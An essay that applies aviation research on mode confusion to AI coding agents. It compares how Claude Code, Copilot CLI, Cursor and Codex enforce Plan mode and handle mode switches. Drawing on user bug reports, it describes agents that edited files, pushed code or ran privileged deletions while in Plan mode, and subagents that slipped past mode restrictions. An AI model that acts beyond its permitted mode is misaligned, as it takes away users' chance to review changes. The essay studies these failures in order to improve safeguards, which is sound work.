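An *automation surprise* occurs when an automated system does something its operator did not expect and cannot immediately explain. Often the system is working as designed, but the operator is mistaken about which mode it is in or what that mode does.

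Indirect mode changes are a common source of surprises. An autopilot that is climbing to a chosen altitude will switch by itself into a mode that levels the aircraft off. Pilots expect this change, but they are less familiar with other triggers, such as a lost sensor signal, a safety limit, or a command meant for something else. The Royal Majesty's receiver changed mode because it lost its signal. The go-around at Nagoya, by contrast, was a direct change that the first officer commanded by accident.

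A surprise at least alerts the operator that something is wrong. Degani was surprised when the cruise control sped his car up on the exit ramp. The officers of the Royal Majesty had no such warning until the ship suddenly veered, a few minutes before it ran aground.

Leveson, Pinnel and colleagues (1997), in *Analyzing Software Specifications for Mode Confusion Potential*, built on Sarter and Woods's findings to list six design features that invite mode confusion. A reviewer can look for them before anyone builds the system. The examples here come from the four accidents:

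- **Ambiguous interfaces:** the same input or display means different things in different modes. The Air Inter pilots used one knob for a speed and an angle.
- **Inconsistent behaviour:** the system responds differently to similar actions. Moving the McCain's steering took two people in some modes and one in another.
- **Indirect mode changes:** the Royal Majesty's receiver went over to dead reckoning when the cable came loose.
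- **Limits on the operator's authority:** the system overrides or refuses what the operator does. The autopilot at Nagoya worked against the first officer's push.
- **Unintended side effects:** a command does something extra. Transferring speed control on the McCain unlinked the throttles.
- **Poor feedback:** the operator gets too little information about the mode. The Royal Majesty's receiver chirped for one second, in another room.

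Software can have all six of these features without malfunctioning. In *Identifying Mode Confusion Potential in Software Design*, a later paper from Leveson's group, Rodriguez, Zimmerman and colleagues complain that designers concentrate on whether software turns inputs into the right outputs, a test that software with all six features can pass.

### How far the comparison with AI agents holds

Training doesn't always prevent mode errors. Pilots train for years and qualify on each type of aircraft, and those in the simulator studies still made them. Some of the people in the accidents were also new to their equipment. The Air Inter captain had 162 hours on the A320 and his co-pilot 61, according to the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives. The McCain's lee helmsman was on loan from a ship with a very different console, according to the Naval Safety Command's *USS John S. McCain (DDG 56)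 Collision*. A programmer can install a coding agent and switch modes within minutes, so if anything, the accidents understate how easily an untrained user will lose track of the mode.

A bigger difference is that an autopilot has fixed functions. In go-around mode it always climbs, and engineers can search its specification for ways it might confuse pilots before it flies. A coding agent's harness is similar, since its rules for prompting and blocking are mostly fixed, but the model's choices are not. A user who knows that Auto mode is on knows what the agent may do without asking, but can't predict which permitted action it will take next.

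A language model can itself be wrong about the mode, and nothing in the two aircraft corresponds to that. The Royal Majesty comes closest, since its autopilot treated dead-reckoning positions as satellite positions. A harness that changes mode without notifying the model creates much the same fault. A program that read the flag would have fixed the problem on the ship, but a model can receive a correct notice and still misread or disregard it. The lessons from aircraft and ships therefore apply with some confidence to the harness and the display, but hardly at all to the model.

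Human monitoring is a weaker safeguard for agents than it was for ships, because agents act faster. The Royal Majesty's officers had more than a day to notice their error and the McCain's crew had about three minutes, but an agent can delete a folder before its user has finished reading the line that announces the command. Jalaeian and colleagues advise that users should be able to spot a pattern faster than they have to respond to it, and no display can ensure that with a running agent. However, a harness can hold a tool call for as long as the user needs to work out which mode is on, whereas an aircraft can't stop in the air while its pilot does the same. Research on drivers taking over from automated cars also has to deal with the lack of a pause.

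Knowing the mode was enough to interpret the Air Inter pilots' number, but an instruction like "Clean up the old tests" is ambiguous in every mode, because it could mean tidying the files or deleting them. Better mode displays would not have helped with that, and a clear mode may even encourage an agent to act on an instruction it should ask about.

Four lessons survive these differences, all of them about the software around the model.

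The mode should appear where the user is already looking, in words that describe its effect. The label "Edits files without asking" is harder to misread than "auto". The French commission similarly asked for the A320's main flight display to show the target value.

If the agent gains authority through a mode switch the user did not make, the signal should last until the user responds. The NTSB asked Raytheon for alarms that continue until someone silences them. A harness could go further and hold the agent's next change until the user acknowledges the new mode. It should do this sparingly, because people soon learn to dismiss a warning that appears at every switch. A switch to a tighter mode seldom needs a warning.

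A check on the mode must use an independent source. Asking the model which mode it is in resembles the hourly plotting on the Royal Majesty, because the model's answer probably comes from the same harness that supplies the status line. Both can be wrong in the same way about what the software enforces. A better check is to have the model attempt something harmless that the mode should block, such as creating an empty file in Plan mode, and see whether the harness stops it. If the model declines to try, the test doesn't show which mode is enforced.

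Finally, a busy moment is a bad time to change who controls what. The NTSB found that rearranging the McCain's controls while the ship was near others had raised the risk of an accident. For a coding agent, the equivalent is switching modes while a command is running or a change is half finished. Users who can choose when to switch should let the agent reach a stopping point first, unless they are switching to stop it doing damage.

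## Modes that the agent is told about but the software does not enforce

An agent can overstep its mode even when nobody has switched modes. In the online-shop example, a model in Plan mode mistook a comment for approval of its plan, but it did no damage because the harness blocked the deletion. Whether a harness blocks such actions depends on how the developer built Plan mode.

In an *instruction-only* Plan mode, the harness adds instructions not to make changes to the model's context, but runs the model's tool calls much as it would in another mode. In an *enforced* Plan mode, the harness also checks each call and refuses those that would change the user's work. Both can show "plan mode on" in the status line, so the user can't tell from the screen whether the harness would block an edit.

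### Plan mode as a prompt

In December 2025, Armin Ronacher found that Claude Code's Plan mode relied on a fairly short prompt (*What Actually Is Claude Code's Plan Mode?*, 2025). He had expected the harness to make the file tools read-only instead. The prompt forbade all edits except to the plan itself and suggested four phases of work, from understanding the request to writing the final plan. The harness then kept reminding the model that it was in a read-only mode.

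The editing tools stayed available throughout, and the agent apparently needed the ordinary edit tool to write its plan, which was a Markdown file. As far as Ronacher could tell, there was no other enforcement.

Ronacher's caution is justified, because he was studying the prompts and tools that the model receives, and a harness that refuses an edit only when the model attempts it could send the same ones. He also writes that he had run Claude Code with all permissions granted from the very beginning, and Plan mode lacks its blocks in such sessions today. A bug report from four months earlier describes the harness blocking the main agent's direct edits. So his account describes well what an instruction-only Plan mode consists of, but it doesn't establish that every Claude Code user had one in 2025.

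### The exception in Claude Code

Anthropic now documents Plan mode as enforced, with one exception. The table shows what happens under the default settings before the user approves a plan.

| Session | The agent tries to edit a source file | The agent tries to run a shell command |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal, Bypass unavailable, Auto available | Claude Code blocks the edit | The permission checker approves or blocks the command |
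| Terminal, Bypass and Auto both unavailable | Claude Code blocks the edit | Read-only commands run, and Claude Code asks about the rest |
| Terminal, Bypass available | The edit goes through | The command runs |
| VS Code chat panel, scripts and apps built on Claude Code | Claude Code keeps its block, even if Bypass is available | The checker decides, or the command needs approval in the usual way |

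Where Claude Code does enforce Plan mode, permissions the user granted earlier don't override the block on edits. In apps built on Claude Code, ordinary file edits during planning still go to the developer's approval function, even if an allow rule or a hook has already approved them.

The third row is the exception. It applies whenever Bypass mode is available, even if the user has never entered it. One startup option adds Bypass to the modes that the user can reach with Shift+Tab, and this alone removes Plan mode's blocks. Setting Bypass as the default in the user's own settings file has the same effect on later terminal sessions. Someone may therefore add the option in case it proves useful later, switch to Plan, and see "plan mode on" when only the instruction in the prompt is preventing edits.

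Protections that apply in every mode, such as deny rules and the critical-path check, would not normally stop an ordinary edit to a source file.

Ronacher's experience suggests why Anthropic might have wanted the exception. He writes that Plan mode at first didn't inherit all his permissions, so it constantly asked for approval, and he gave up on it. A person who has accepted an unsupervised agent may well want it to plan without interruptions too. But other people turn on Plan mode because they want a pause before anything changes, and nothing in the label indicates that edits are still possible. A label such as "Plan mode on, edits not blocked" would be more accurate, though clumsier.

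A user who wants the blocks can start the terminal session without Bypass, but then can't switch to Bypass later in that session. The VS Code chat panel keeps Plan mode's blocks and still lets the user choose Bypass after planning.

### Copilot CLI: from an instruction to a block

GitHub (2026) added Plan mode to Copilot CLI, its coding agent for the terminal, on 21 January 2026. In this mode, the agent was supposed to ask questions and build a plan "before writing any code". Users of three early versions reported that it went on to write the code.

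One of these users, on version 0.0.411, asked the agent to check whether an app's logs were reaching a logging service, to run the app, and to explain what needed to be done. The agent found a bug, a background task that the program never started, and fixed it immediately. The fix was correct, but it reached the project's main branch before the user noticed. The user believed that the agent had left Plan mode by itself. If so, the mode did change, and the case belongs with switches that nobody asked for.

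On version 0.0.397, a user asked the agent to investigate missing files and update a set of agent instructions. The agent wrote the plan, then edited three files and pushed the changes without waiting for approval.

The complaint about version 0.0.416 is weaker because the user had asked for the work. After the agent presented its plan, the user typed "Implement the new feature" into the feedback box, along with a request to set up a configuration file. The agent edited four files and ran the tests while the session was still in Plan mode. The user objected that it should have suggested leaving Plan mode first, as GitHub's instructions to the model required.

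GitHub later limited the tools themselves. Arithmomaniac, a user of version 0.0.421-0, reported that entering Plan mode cut the agent's tools from about 47 to four. The agent could no longer do harmless things such as collecting results from background subagents or using its own to-do list. One of the four remaining tools was PowerShell, a command shell that can write files as well as read them, so the agent still had the most general way to alter a file unless GitHub restricted the shell in some other way.

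In July 2026, the harness began to enforce Plan mode. According to NewReleases' *npm @github/copilot 1.0.71-2*, it now blocks any built-in tool call that would modify the workspace, including shell commands that change files. This would have stopped the edits on versions 0.0.397 and 0.0.416, whatever permissions the model inferred. It would not have stopped the logging fix if, as that user believed, the agent had already left Plan mode. The block also doesn't cover external tools that the user has connected, for example through MCP (Model Context Protocol), a standard for linking agents to other services. An agent could still use such a tool to change a database or close a ticket while planning.

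GitHub soon had to loosen the block. NewReleases' *npm @github/copilot 1.0.74* (2026) records that by 23 July, Plan mode let the agent write planning files in the session's folder and blocked "clear file mutations" elsewhere. The word "clear" suggests that Plan mode may allow commands whose effects the harness cannot determine in advance.

### Cursor and Codex

In *PLAN mode is utterly broken and should be removed (another new problem)*, a user of Cursor 2.2.43, built on 19 December 2025, lists two commands the agent issued in Plan mode. One would have installed four packages into the system's copy of Python, but the user cancelled it. The other would have used administrator rights to delete twelve lines from a deployed file, and it failed only because it needed a password. The user had already warned the agent about an earlier breach in that session, and Cursor kept reminding the agent that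 Plan mode was still active, in a message that included the words "You MUST NOT make any edits".

A Cursor staff member confirmed that the issue was known and said the team was working on a fix. The user later reported a week of heavy use without the issue recurring. The agents had become more careful even in Cursor's ordinary agent mode, which lets them edit freely, so the improvement probably came from a change in the models or their prompts rather than a new block on tool calls.

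Other users also continued to have the problem. In *Plan mode triggers code changes*, staff still called it a known issue and said they had seen it across models. Panos, in *Opus 4.6 writing code in plan mode*, got the same answer and a suggestion to put the restriction in a rules file. That is a poor remedy because a rules file only adds another instruction, and the model had already failed to follow the ones it had.

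Arya_Bhatt persuaded the agent to write files in Plan mode, then asked Cursor, in *Better access management when agent in different mode*, to tie write access to the mode. According to the reply, Plan mode should now edit only Markdown files. This restriction lets the agent write its plan and protects most source code from the editing tool, but by itself it would not stop shell commands like the two above.

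There is less evidence about Codex. In *Codex edits files even "Chat" Mode*, a user complains that Codex changed files in a mode meant for conversation. OpenAI's documentation, as the user quotes it, recommended Chat to people who "just want to chat" or to plan before starting. That sentence describes the mode's purpose without promising that it blocks anything, so the complaint is better evidence of what users expect from the name than of a malfunction. The Codex menu described earlier has no Chat entry. Someone who wants to discuss code without edits can choose the read-only sandbox, which the operating system enforces.

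All these reports are complaints, so they show that the failure happens but not how often. Few people write to a forum about an agent that correctly stopped after planning.

### Subagents that did not inherit the mode

A harness can enforce Plan mode on the main agent but fail to enforce it on subagents. Johnson, in *Critical Bug*, reprints a report dated 8 August 2025 about Claude Code 1.0.71. Plan mode blocked the main agent's attempts to write files, but when the main agent started a subagent to draft documentation, the subagent created a 13-kilobyte file called `IMPLEMENTATION_ROADMAP.md`. According to the log, this happened about six minutes after Plan mode began and ten minutes before it ended. According to the report, the fault was reproducible every time.

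The main agent had explicitly requested the file, which was itself a kind of plan, so no source code changed. But the subagent could have changed source code the same way. According to the report, the subagent ran with its own permissions, and the harness never applied the parent's mode to them. The log is consistent with this explanation.

Anthropic has since closed this gap. A subagent whose definition says it may edit files without asking still runs in Plan mode if the main session does. Anthropic's reason is that handing work to a subagent should not be a way to avoid review of the plan. Anthropic also denies the built-in subagent for exploring code the file-writing tools in every mode. In a terminal session with Bypass available, however, Plan mode is only an instruction, so a subagent that inherits it presumably gets only that instruction.

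Other products have also failed to apply a mode's restrictions to subagents. In *Ask mode uses a subagent to bypass restrictions of Ask mode*, a Cursor user reports having to stop a subagent that was about to query a database from a supposedly read-only session. The *Plan Mode* page in the documentation for AgentScope, a toolkit for building agents, says that child agents don't yet inherit the mode's restrictions but will in a future release.

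### Why a model may act anyway

The explanations that users and staff offer are hypotheses drawn from single sessions, and some fit certain cases better than others.

The simplest explanation is that the request sounded like an order. "Implement the new feature" is plainly an order, and a request to update some instructions arguably is too. Copilot's prompt told the model not to start unless the user explicitly asked, and gave "implement it" as an example of asking. Cursor's reminder told the model to carry out the plan if the user wanted it to. Both companies thus left the model to decide when the restriction ended. If the model misreads the user's intent, it also drops the restriction, exactly when the user needs it. This explanation doesn't fit the agent that fixed the logging bug, because that user had asked only for a test run and an analysis.

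A second possibility is that the agent treated an existing plan as permission. The user of version 0.0.397 noticed that a plan file from an earlier task was still in place, and suspected that the agent took the new request as a continuation of that task. A user of version 1.0.12 similarly reported that the agent finished the one item requested and then continued through the rest of a saved plan. This explanation is plausible because a plan file often reads the same before and after approval. Unless the harness records the approval somewhere, a model that opens the file later cannot determine whether the user approved the plan.

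The Cursor case suggests that an agent can put finishing the task ahead of obeying the reminder. If the report is accurate, the reminder appeared immediately before the forbidden commands, so the model had the information and acted against it. The report attributes this to the agent becoming "solution-focused". But the user had the model write at least one of the bug reports in that thread, and a model's later explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence of the cause. The logging case fits the same pattern, with an obvious bug and an easy fix.

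Cursor's staff also blame long conversations, where they say the model is more likely to stop following the planning constraint. They recommend starting a new chat, particularly when returning to Plan mode after a period of editing. This advice doesn't distinguish between two possible causes, since the conversation may be too long or it may contain so many permitted edits that the model keeps editing. Comparing a long conversation that contains only reading with an equally long one full of edits would help to separate them.

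These explanations differ in whether the agent made a mode error. A model that took "implement" as the end of planning was wrong about which mode applied, whereas one that understood the reminder and ran the command anyway failed to comply. The tool call looks the same in either case, much as the Air Inter descent would have looked the same after a slip or a mode error. A clearer notice might help with a mode error but would do little about noncompliance, while blocking the call works against both.

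### When an instruction might be enough

The argument for relying on an instruction is that an agent has to explore before it can plan, and exploring often means running commands that are hard to classify as read-only or not. The command `sed` can print a few lines of a file or rewrite it. `find` can list old files or delete them. A test suite may leave cache files behind or alter a database, which can't be predicted from its name. The Copilot user with the logging problem had asked the agent to run the app while the agent was in Plan mode, and a strict rule against anything that might write to disk could have blocked that request.

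Hard limits can break legitimate work, as the cut to four tools in Copilot CLI did. *Explore sub-agents silently cannot complete file-writing tasks (e.g. write to `/tmp`)* describes another case in Cursor, where read-only subagents couldn't save their findings even in the temporary folder. They put the text in their final message instead, without warning, and the main agent failed to find the file it expected.

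Ronacher asks why he needs a separate mode at all when he could just ask the model to plan with him. He prefers to keep the plan in a file he can see and edit. He notes that another coding agent, pi, has no Plan mode, and that Amp was removing its own.

This is a reasonable argument for having no Plan mode, but a weaker one for having a Plan mode that doesn't block anything. Someone who types "let's just plan for now" knows that the agent may misunderstand. A named mode with its own indicator encourages more trust than a typed request, and several of the users above clearly thought the software enforced it.

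File edits are worth guarding even though shell commands are difficult to guard. When the model calls an editing tool, the harness can check which file the call would change, so it can allow edits to the plan file and refuse all others without judging intent.

Deciding which shell commands to allow takes judgement, which a permission checker can supply, as Claude Code's does during planning. The checker can consider a command's purpose, so it might approve a test run that a fixed list would refuse. It can also be wrong. Its default rules for Auto mode permit local file operations in the working directory, and if it applied them unchanged during planning, it could approve a shell command that rewrites a source file.

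A sandbox avoids that risk if it makes the project folder read-only, because the operating system then refuses the write whatever the command is called. The sandbox still needs a writable temporary folder, or the agent will have the same trouble as Cursor's subagents. Tests that must write inside the project can run in a disposable copy. An ordinary sandbox that lets commands write to the project doesn't help. Claude Code seems to allow for this. When the checker isn't available during planning, Claude Code asks about commands outside its read-only list, even if the user has let sandboxed commands run without approval.

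Neither a read-only folder nor a copy of the project protects a remote database or an issue tracker. To protect those, the harness can require approval for any connected tool that isn't known to be read-only, or the user can give the agent an account that can read but not write. Relying on an instruction alone makes sense when everything the agent can reach is disposable, as in a container with no network access and a fresh copy of the code.

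## What causes a switch, including switches nobody asked for

Even a strictly enforced Plan mode protects the user's files only while the session stays in it. In Claude Code, a user can leave a mode by pressing a key, choosing from a menu, approving a plan or answering a permission prompt. A settings file or a new default can set the mode before the session starts, and in some products the agent can ask for a switch.

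### The key that cycles through modes

In a Claude Code terminal session, pressing Shift+Tab switches to the next mode in a fixed order, which depends on whether the user made Bypass mode available at startup. The table shows the number of presses needed to reach each mode from Manual mode when Auto mode is available.

| Presses from Manual | Bypass unavailable | Bypass available |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Accept Edits | Accept Edits |
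| 2 | Plan | Plan |
| 3 | Auto | Bypass |
| 4 | Manual | Auto |

A user who has learned to press three times to get from Manual to Auto will therefore land in Bypass if they started the session with one extra option. Anthropic documents this order and notes that Claude Code doesn't ask for confirmation when the user cycles to Auto. Claude Code shows the Bypass warning at startup, before any switch, and doesn't show it in later sessions once the user has accepted it.

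An advantage of this order is that a single press takes the session from Auto to Manual, so a user who sees the agent doing something alarming can tighten the mode at once. If Bypass came last in the cycle, the user would have to go through it to get to Manual.

Other products use the same key but cycle through modes in a different order. In Grok Build, xAI's coding agent, one press from the normal mode leads to Plan, according to xAI's *Plan Mode* (2026). In Claude Code, one press from Manual leads to Accept Edits. Someone used to Grok Build could therefore press the key in Claude Code to make the agent stop and plan, but give it permission to edit instead.

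Keys meant for something else can also trigger a switch. In *Option to disable mode-switch suggestions*, a Cursor user reports that pressing Command+Enter, their shortcut for sending messages, accepted a suggested switch to Plan mode. Returning to Agent mode, Cursor's ordinary mode, took three presses of Shift+Tab. The accidental switch was only a nuisance because Plan mode is more restrictive than Agent mode.

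### Menus

A menu lets the user pick a mode without going through the others, but it may not be clear what the choice applies to. In *Unexpected mode change*, a Cursor user stopped the agent, edited an earlier prompt and resent it in Agent mode. The user then quickly switched a second, queued prompt to Plan, and the first prompt ran in Plan mode too. Staff explained that Cursor keeps one mode for the whole agent, not one for each prompt. With the modes reversed, the same fault could leave the agent free to edit when the user had asked for a plan.

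The menu can also show the wrong mode. In *Mode dropdown shows Agent but assistant is stuck in Plan/Ask mode*, the agent refused to edit although the menu showed Agent. Staff confirmed that the interface doesn't always match the instructions sent to the model. In *Critical state isolation failure*, they also acknowledged that the mode can switch incorrectly when a user changes modes mid-chat, and suggested starting a new chat instead.

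### Approvals that also change the mode

When Claude Code presents a finished plan, the user has to decide whether the plan is good and how closely to supervise the work. One answer settles both. The option to approve and continue with little supervision has three possible wordings:

- Normally, it approves the plan and switches to Auto mode.
- If Auto mode is unavailable, it switches to Accept Edits.
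- If the user started the session with Bypass enabled, it switches to Bypass, which the option spells out in capital letters.

A user who picks this option by habit will give the agent different amounts of authority in different sessions. The other approval option still prompts the user for each edit, and a third option continues planning.

Shift+Tab is riskier in Plan mode than anywhere else in Claude Code. It leaves Plan mode while the agent is still planning, but once the approval prompt is open, it approves the plan and the agent starts editing. A user who wants to leave Plan mode without approving the plan has to press Escape first. If the prompt appears just as the user reaches for Shift+Tab, they can approve a plan they haven't read. This is an example of the ambiguous interfaces on Leveson and colleagues' list. Grok Build avoids the problem by using `a` to approve and `q` to quit.

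Claude Code can also offer a switch when it asks about a shell command in Manual or Accept Edits mode, by including the option "Yes, and switch to auto mode" in the prompt. Choosing it changes how Claude Code handles the rest of the session, though the user may be thinking only about that command. Claude Code omits the option when the user's own rule or script forced the prompt, because Auto mode would still show such prompts.

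In Anthropic's usage data, people reject 39 percent of plans and 3 percent of individual permission requests, which suggests that they pay more attention to plans. If so, the plan prompt is the better place to offer a switch. But a user can read a plan carefully and still overlook that the option to approve it also switches the mode.

### Startup flags and settings files

A Claude Code terminal session starts in the mode set by a startup flag. Without one, it uses the mode set in a settings file, or the built-in default if no file sets one. Two of the flags are easy to confuse. `--dangerously-skip-permissions` starts the session in Bypass mode, while `--allow-dangerously-skip-permissions` only adds Bypass to the modes that Shift+Tab cycles through.

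The settings value `default` still selects Manual mode, so a user who deletes that line as redundant will find new sessions starting in Auto.

Claude Code ignores some settings without an error message:

- If a project's settings file asks for Bypass, a terminal session starts in Manual.
- If a project's settings file asks for Auto, Claude Code disregards the value and uses the built-in default, even if the user's personal file names another mode.
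- Cloud sessions disregard a request for Bypass or Don't Ask.
- The VS Code extension doesn't read project files for the starting mode, so a team that makes Plan the project's default gets it only in the terminal.

Taken literally, the documentation implies that in the second case, Claude Code can end up in Auto even though the user chose Manual. If a user's personal file sets Manual and the project's file sets Auto, Claude Code ignores both settings and uses the built-in default, which is now Auto.

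Such requests should be ignored because anyone can put a settings file in a repository, and downloading someone else's code should not give an agent more authority. Anthropic gives this reason for the rule on cloud sessions. But a line at startup naming the ignored setting would warn the user and keep the protection.

A setting that seems unrelated to permissions can change the mode. Before version 2.1.302, scripts that ran Claude Code without naming a mode could start in Auto if the user had turned off telemetry, which sends usage data to Anthropic. Such scripts now start in Manual, so an old one may stop working after an update because Claude Code denies its calls.

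An administrator can change the mode of a session that is already running. If an administrator turns off Auto mode, the session leaves it when the new setting arrives and shows "auto mode disabled by settings". Before version 2.1.251, the session stayed in Auto until it ended. Like the pause after repeated blocks, this is an indirect switch to a more restrictive mode.

A user in *Plan mode default not working* had set Cursor's default mode to Plan, but new agents in one view kept starting in Agent mode. Staff eventually wrote that the setting had not worked for a long time and that they would remove it in version 2.5.

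### A new default for many users at once

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) described a default in which Claude Code asked for approval before running commands or changing files. To use Auto mode, users had to start Claude Code with a special flag and then cycle to the mode, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. On 7 August 2026, Anthropic announced that new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans would start in Auto from 14 August.

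No running session changed mode on that date, but users who had never chosen a mode found the agent with more authority in their next session. For them, the change worked like a switch to a looser mode, made for everyone at once. Vonk (2026), in *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code*, had already chosen Auto in June and considers the new default a different matter, because "a default also applies to everyone who never thought about it".

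Users who had set no default got a notice the first time a session started in Auto because of the change. The terminal showed it once, at the top of the session, and VS Code showed it as a card that stayed until the user dismissed it. Users whose personal settings named another mode kept that mode and got a one-time prompt to choose whether to change it. If an administrator had set the default, nothing changed.

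The terminal notice resembles the chirp of the Royal Majesty's receiver because it appears once and soon scrolls out of view. The status bar still shows the mode, but a user with no reason to suspect a change may not look at it. The VS Code card is closer to the persistent alarm the NTSB wanted.

Users of Manual mode get used to seeing each edit before it happens, which lets them write a loose instruction and correct the agent at the first prompt. Auto mode doesn't prompt for ordinary edits, and this is easy to overlook. A user waiting for a prompt might assume the agent is still reading when it is already editing.

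Anthropic's evidence that the checker stops more dangerous commands than people do is a good argument for the new default. But the change can make the typical session safer and still take away a check that careful users relied on.

Old advice also becomes misleading. Soldani (2026) warns in *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* that guidance written three months earlier can be the opposite of what is now true. He says an organisation should first decide what the default mode is and who may change it. In October, Anthropic announced that most of its other Claude apps would follow on the same three plans.

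### When the agent asks for the switch

Some harnesses let the model start a mode switch itself. When a task looks ambiguous, Grok Build's agent can enter Plan mode without asking. This switch restricts the agent further, so the risk is low, but any earlier Auto or always-approve setting returns when planning ends.

Since version 2.4, Cursor's agent has been able to request a switch in either direction. The user is supposed to approve the switch, unless the *Auto-Approved Mode Transitions* setting allows it in advance. But several users report that Cursor went from Plan to Agent mode without their approval, in one case before version 2.4.

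The most damaging case, described in *PLAN mode switches to AGENT mode without user input, causes extensive damage*, involved a build dated 26 November 2025. A user had created and revised a plan, then asked for further changes, which failed with an error. The user left the desk and came back to find about 50 new files, and also reported deleted files and lost data. The conversation contained an order to implement the plan and keep going until every item was done. It looked like a message from the user, but the user had never typed it.

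Cursor's own agent wrote the analysis in that report and blamed the tool that creates plans, which may have marked the plan as approved. Staff already knew about plans running without confirmation and found the suggestion helpful, but they did not confirm the cause. The order began "Implement the plan as specified". The same words appear in the later thread about the incorrect menu, whose user was trying to leave Plan mode, so they are probably standard text that Cursor sends when a user tells it to build a plan. If so, something triggered that step while nobody was at the keyboard. The model did not misread the user, because it received what looked like a clear order.

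An ambiguous message from the user can also cause a switch. In *Plan mode executes on ambiguous phrasing*, Baumgarten (2026) reports that he was discussing a heading for a plan with an agent running a build of 3 March. He wrote "let's use it", meaning that the agent should put the heading in the plan. The agent instead carried out the whole plan and changed files.

Staff replied that Cursor should not move from Plan to Agent mode automatically unless the user has listed `plan->agent` among the approved transitions. The switch happened again, and Baumgarten said he saw no request for approval. Staff could not reproduce the problem. They suggested adding a rule to reinforce the right behaviour, and later wrote that an update had addressed the problem.

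In January, staff gave an explanation that fits this case. They wrote in *Plan mode: How to prevent Cursor from switching to agent mode automatically?* that Plan mode had all tools enabled, so whether the agent kept planning or started acting depended on how the model interpreted the user's messages, "not strict logic". No setting at the time could block the switch. Staff recommended asking questions in Ask mode, which has only search tools, and returning to Plan mode to write the plan.

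### A rejected switch that happened anyway

*I can't believe this bug is back again*, a report on a build of 9 April 2026, describes a switch that was refused and took effect anyway. The events came in this order:

1. The agent asked about the scope of the work, and the user gave an emphatic answer.
2. The agent replied that the plan already covered this. It called `SwitchMode`, the tool for requesting a new mode, and asked for Agent mode.
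3. The tool returned a message that the user had rejected the switch, and that the agent should not try again.
4. Cursor then sent the model another message: "You are now in Agent mode." It added an instruction to continue with the task.
5. The user noticed before the agent had changed any files, and told it to go back to Plan mode.

Staff described the contradiction as a *race* between the rejection and the mode update. A race is a fault in which two operations overlap and the result depends on which finishes first. Here, Cursor had to answer the model's request and also update its own record of the mode. If the record starts to change as soon as the agent makes the request, a rejection can arrive too late to stop the change. Cursor then builds its next message to the model from the new record.

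| Moment | Mode in Cursor's record | Latest message to the model | User's believed mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the request | Plan | Plan mode is active | Plan |
| After the rejection | Plan, or already Agent | The user rejected the switch | Plan |
| After the next message | Agent | The session is in Agent mode | Plan, until the user noticed |

This order of events fits the report, but nobody outside Cursor can confirm it. Staff needed the request ID to trace what happened, and the user did not provide it.

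The user doesn't mention clicking anything, so it is also unclear who rejected the switch. In *Don't skip plan mode if I don't respond fast enough*, which is about a later version, staff explain that an approval request expires after 15 seconds. If that happens while the user is working in another window, Cursor tells the agent that the user rejected the switch. The same thing may have happened in April, though staff have not connected the two cases.

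The race explains the fourth step but not the second, in which the agent mistook an answer for an order. Cursor may have contributed to that mistake by instructing the model both to proactively switch to the best mode and to make no edits until the user explicitly asked. As a workaround, staff advised users to turn off automatic switching and add "stay in plan mode" to their answers.

The harness could prevent the race by treating the switch as a single operation. It would wait for the user's decision, change its record of the mode only if the user agreed, and then base every message on that record. The agent would wait slightly longer for an answer. The model could still misread the user and request an unwanted switch, but the mode would not change if the user rejected it.

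### Approving switches in advance

Cursor's Auto-Approved Mode Transitions setting was originally a list of transitions that users entered themselves. *"Auto-Approved Mode Transitions" setting not working in v2.4.0* describes how one user found that the input looked like an ordinary text field, but Cursor discarded an entry unless the user pressed Enter. That mistake was harmless, because Cursor would keep asking before it switched. A forgotten `plan->agent` entry would be worse, because each time the model misread the user and tried to switch, Cursor would move to the less restricted mode without asking.

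Users also ran into the opposite problem. *Cursor cant jump automatically to build mode anymore* (ibutab, 2026) reports that in April Cursor blocked every switch from Plan to Agent. Staff thought the likely cause was an earlier click on "Don't ask again" or "Never". After such a click, Cursor silently rejected each request, and the interface then had no way to undo the choice. The label "Don't ask again" doesn't make clear whether Cursor will accept or reject later requests.

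The setting is now a single toggle, *Auto-Approve Mode Transitions*. Turning it on clears the old refusal, and turning it off again brings the question back. According to staff, the toggle covers all mode changes. It is simpler than the list, but users can no longer let the agent enter Plan mode freely while requiring approval before it leaves.

### Remedies and their costs

Jalaeian and colleagues say the current mode should always be visible, and that a mode change should give clear notice, leave the system stable and include measures against unintended behaviour. They revised their guidelines after feedback from 21 practitioners but say they still need to be tested empirically, so the guidelines are better used as a checklist than as proven remedies.

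One such measure is to require a menu or a typed command to give the agent more authority. Shift+Tab could then move only towards tighter modes, so an accidental press could never loosen them. This would annoy people who switch to Auto many times a day, and new users would have to learn two controls. A smaller change would be to apply a mode only when the user stops pressing the key. The agent would then not briefly enter Bypass on the way to Auto, but every switch would be slightly delayed.

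A dedicated button for leaving Plan mode is harder to misread than a typed remark. Snowflake's *Agent mode and Plan mode* describes a Build button on the plan that switches to Agent mode and starts the work. Baumgarten suggested that Cursor should block edits until the user clicks such a button. This works only if the harness accepts nothing except an actual click. In the November case, the order to build apparently came from Cursor itself.

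A confirmation prompt would have caught several of the switches above, but it interrupts the user. Jalaeian and colleagues rank interruptions near the top of their scale of assertiveness and advise designers to use them sparingly. Users may also miss the prompt. One Cursor user accidentally dismissed a countdown that suggested Plan mode, and asked in *How to re-enable "Switch to Plan Mode" countdown/reminder?* how to get it back. Another, in *Enable Plan Mode Auto-Switch*, kept missing the prompt because it disappeared after a few seconds.

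The harness also needs a rule for requests to switch modes that nobody answers. The safe rule is to reject a switch to a looser mode but normally allow a switch to a stricter one, because the user loses little if the agent plans first. Cursor rejects both. The user who complained about the 15-second limit had explicitly asked for Plan mode in the prompt and then turned to another task, so the time limit overrode a clear instruction. If only loosening needed confirmation, Cursor would also interrupt people less often, but an agent working overnight would wait in Plan mode until morning.

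A persistent indicator doesn't interrupt anyone, but users have to look at it. Claude Code's status bar always shows the mode's name and a symbol, which is a pause sign for Manual and Plan and a double arrow for the other four modes. The symbol shows whether the agent waits for the user or keeps going, but it doesn't show how much the agent may do. For example, the restrictive Don't Ask mode has the same arrow as Bypass. Colour-coding the amount of authority would help users who can distinguish the colours. An indicator also fails to help if it is wrong, as Cursor's menu was.

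Finally, a harness can record who or what caused each switch. Anthropic says Claude Code can export an event for each mode change, with the old mode, the new mode and usually a trigger such as `shift_tab` or `exit_plan_mode`. In both the November and April cases, Cursor's staff had to ask users for request identifiers to trace what had happened. Cursor keeps no such traces for users who have turned on its Privacy Mode. A log on the user's computer could have identified the cause without sending the conversation to anyone.

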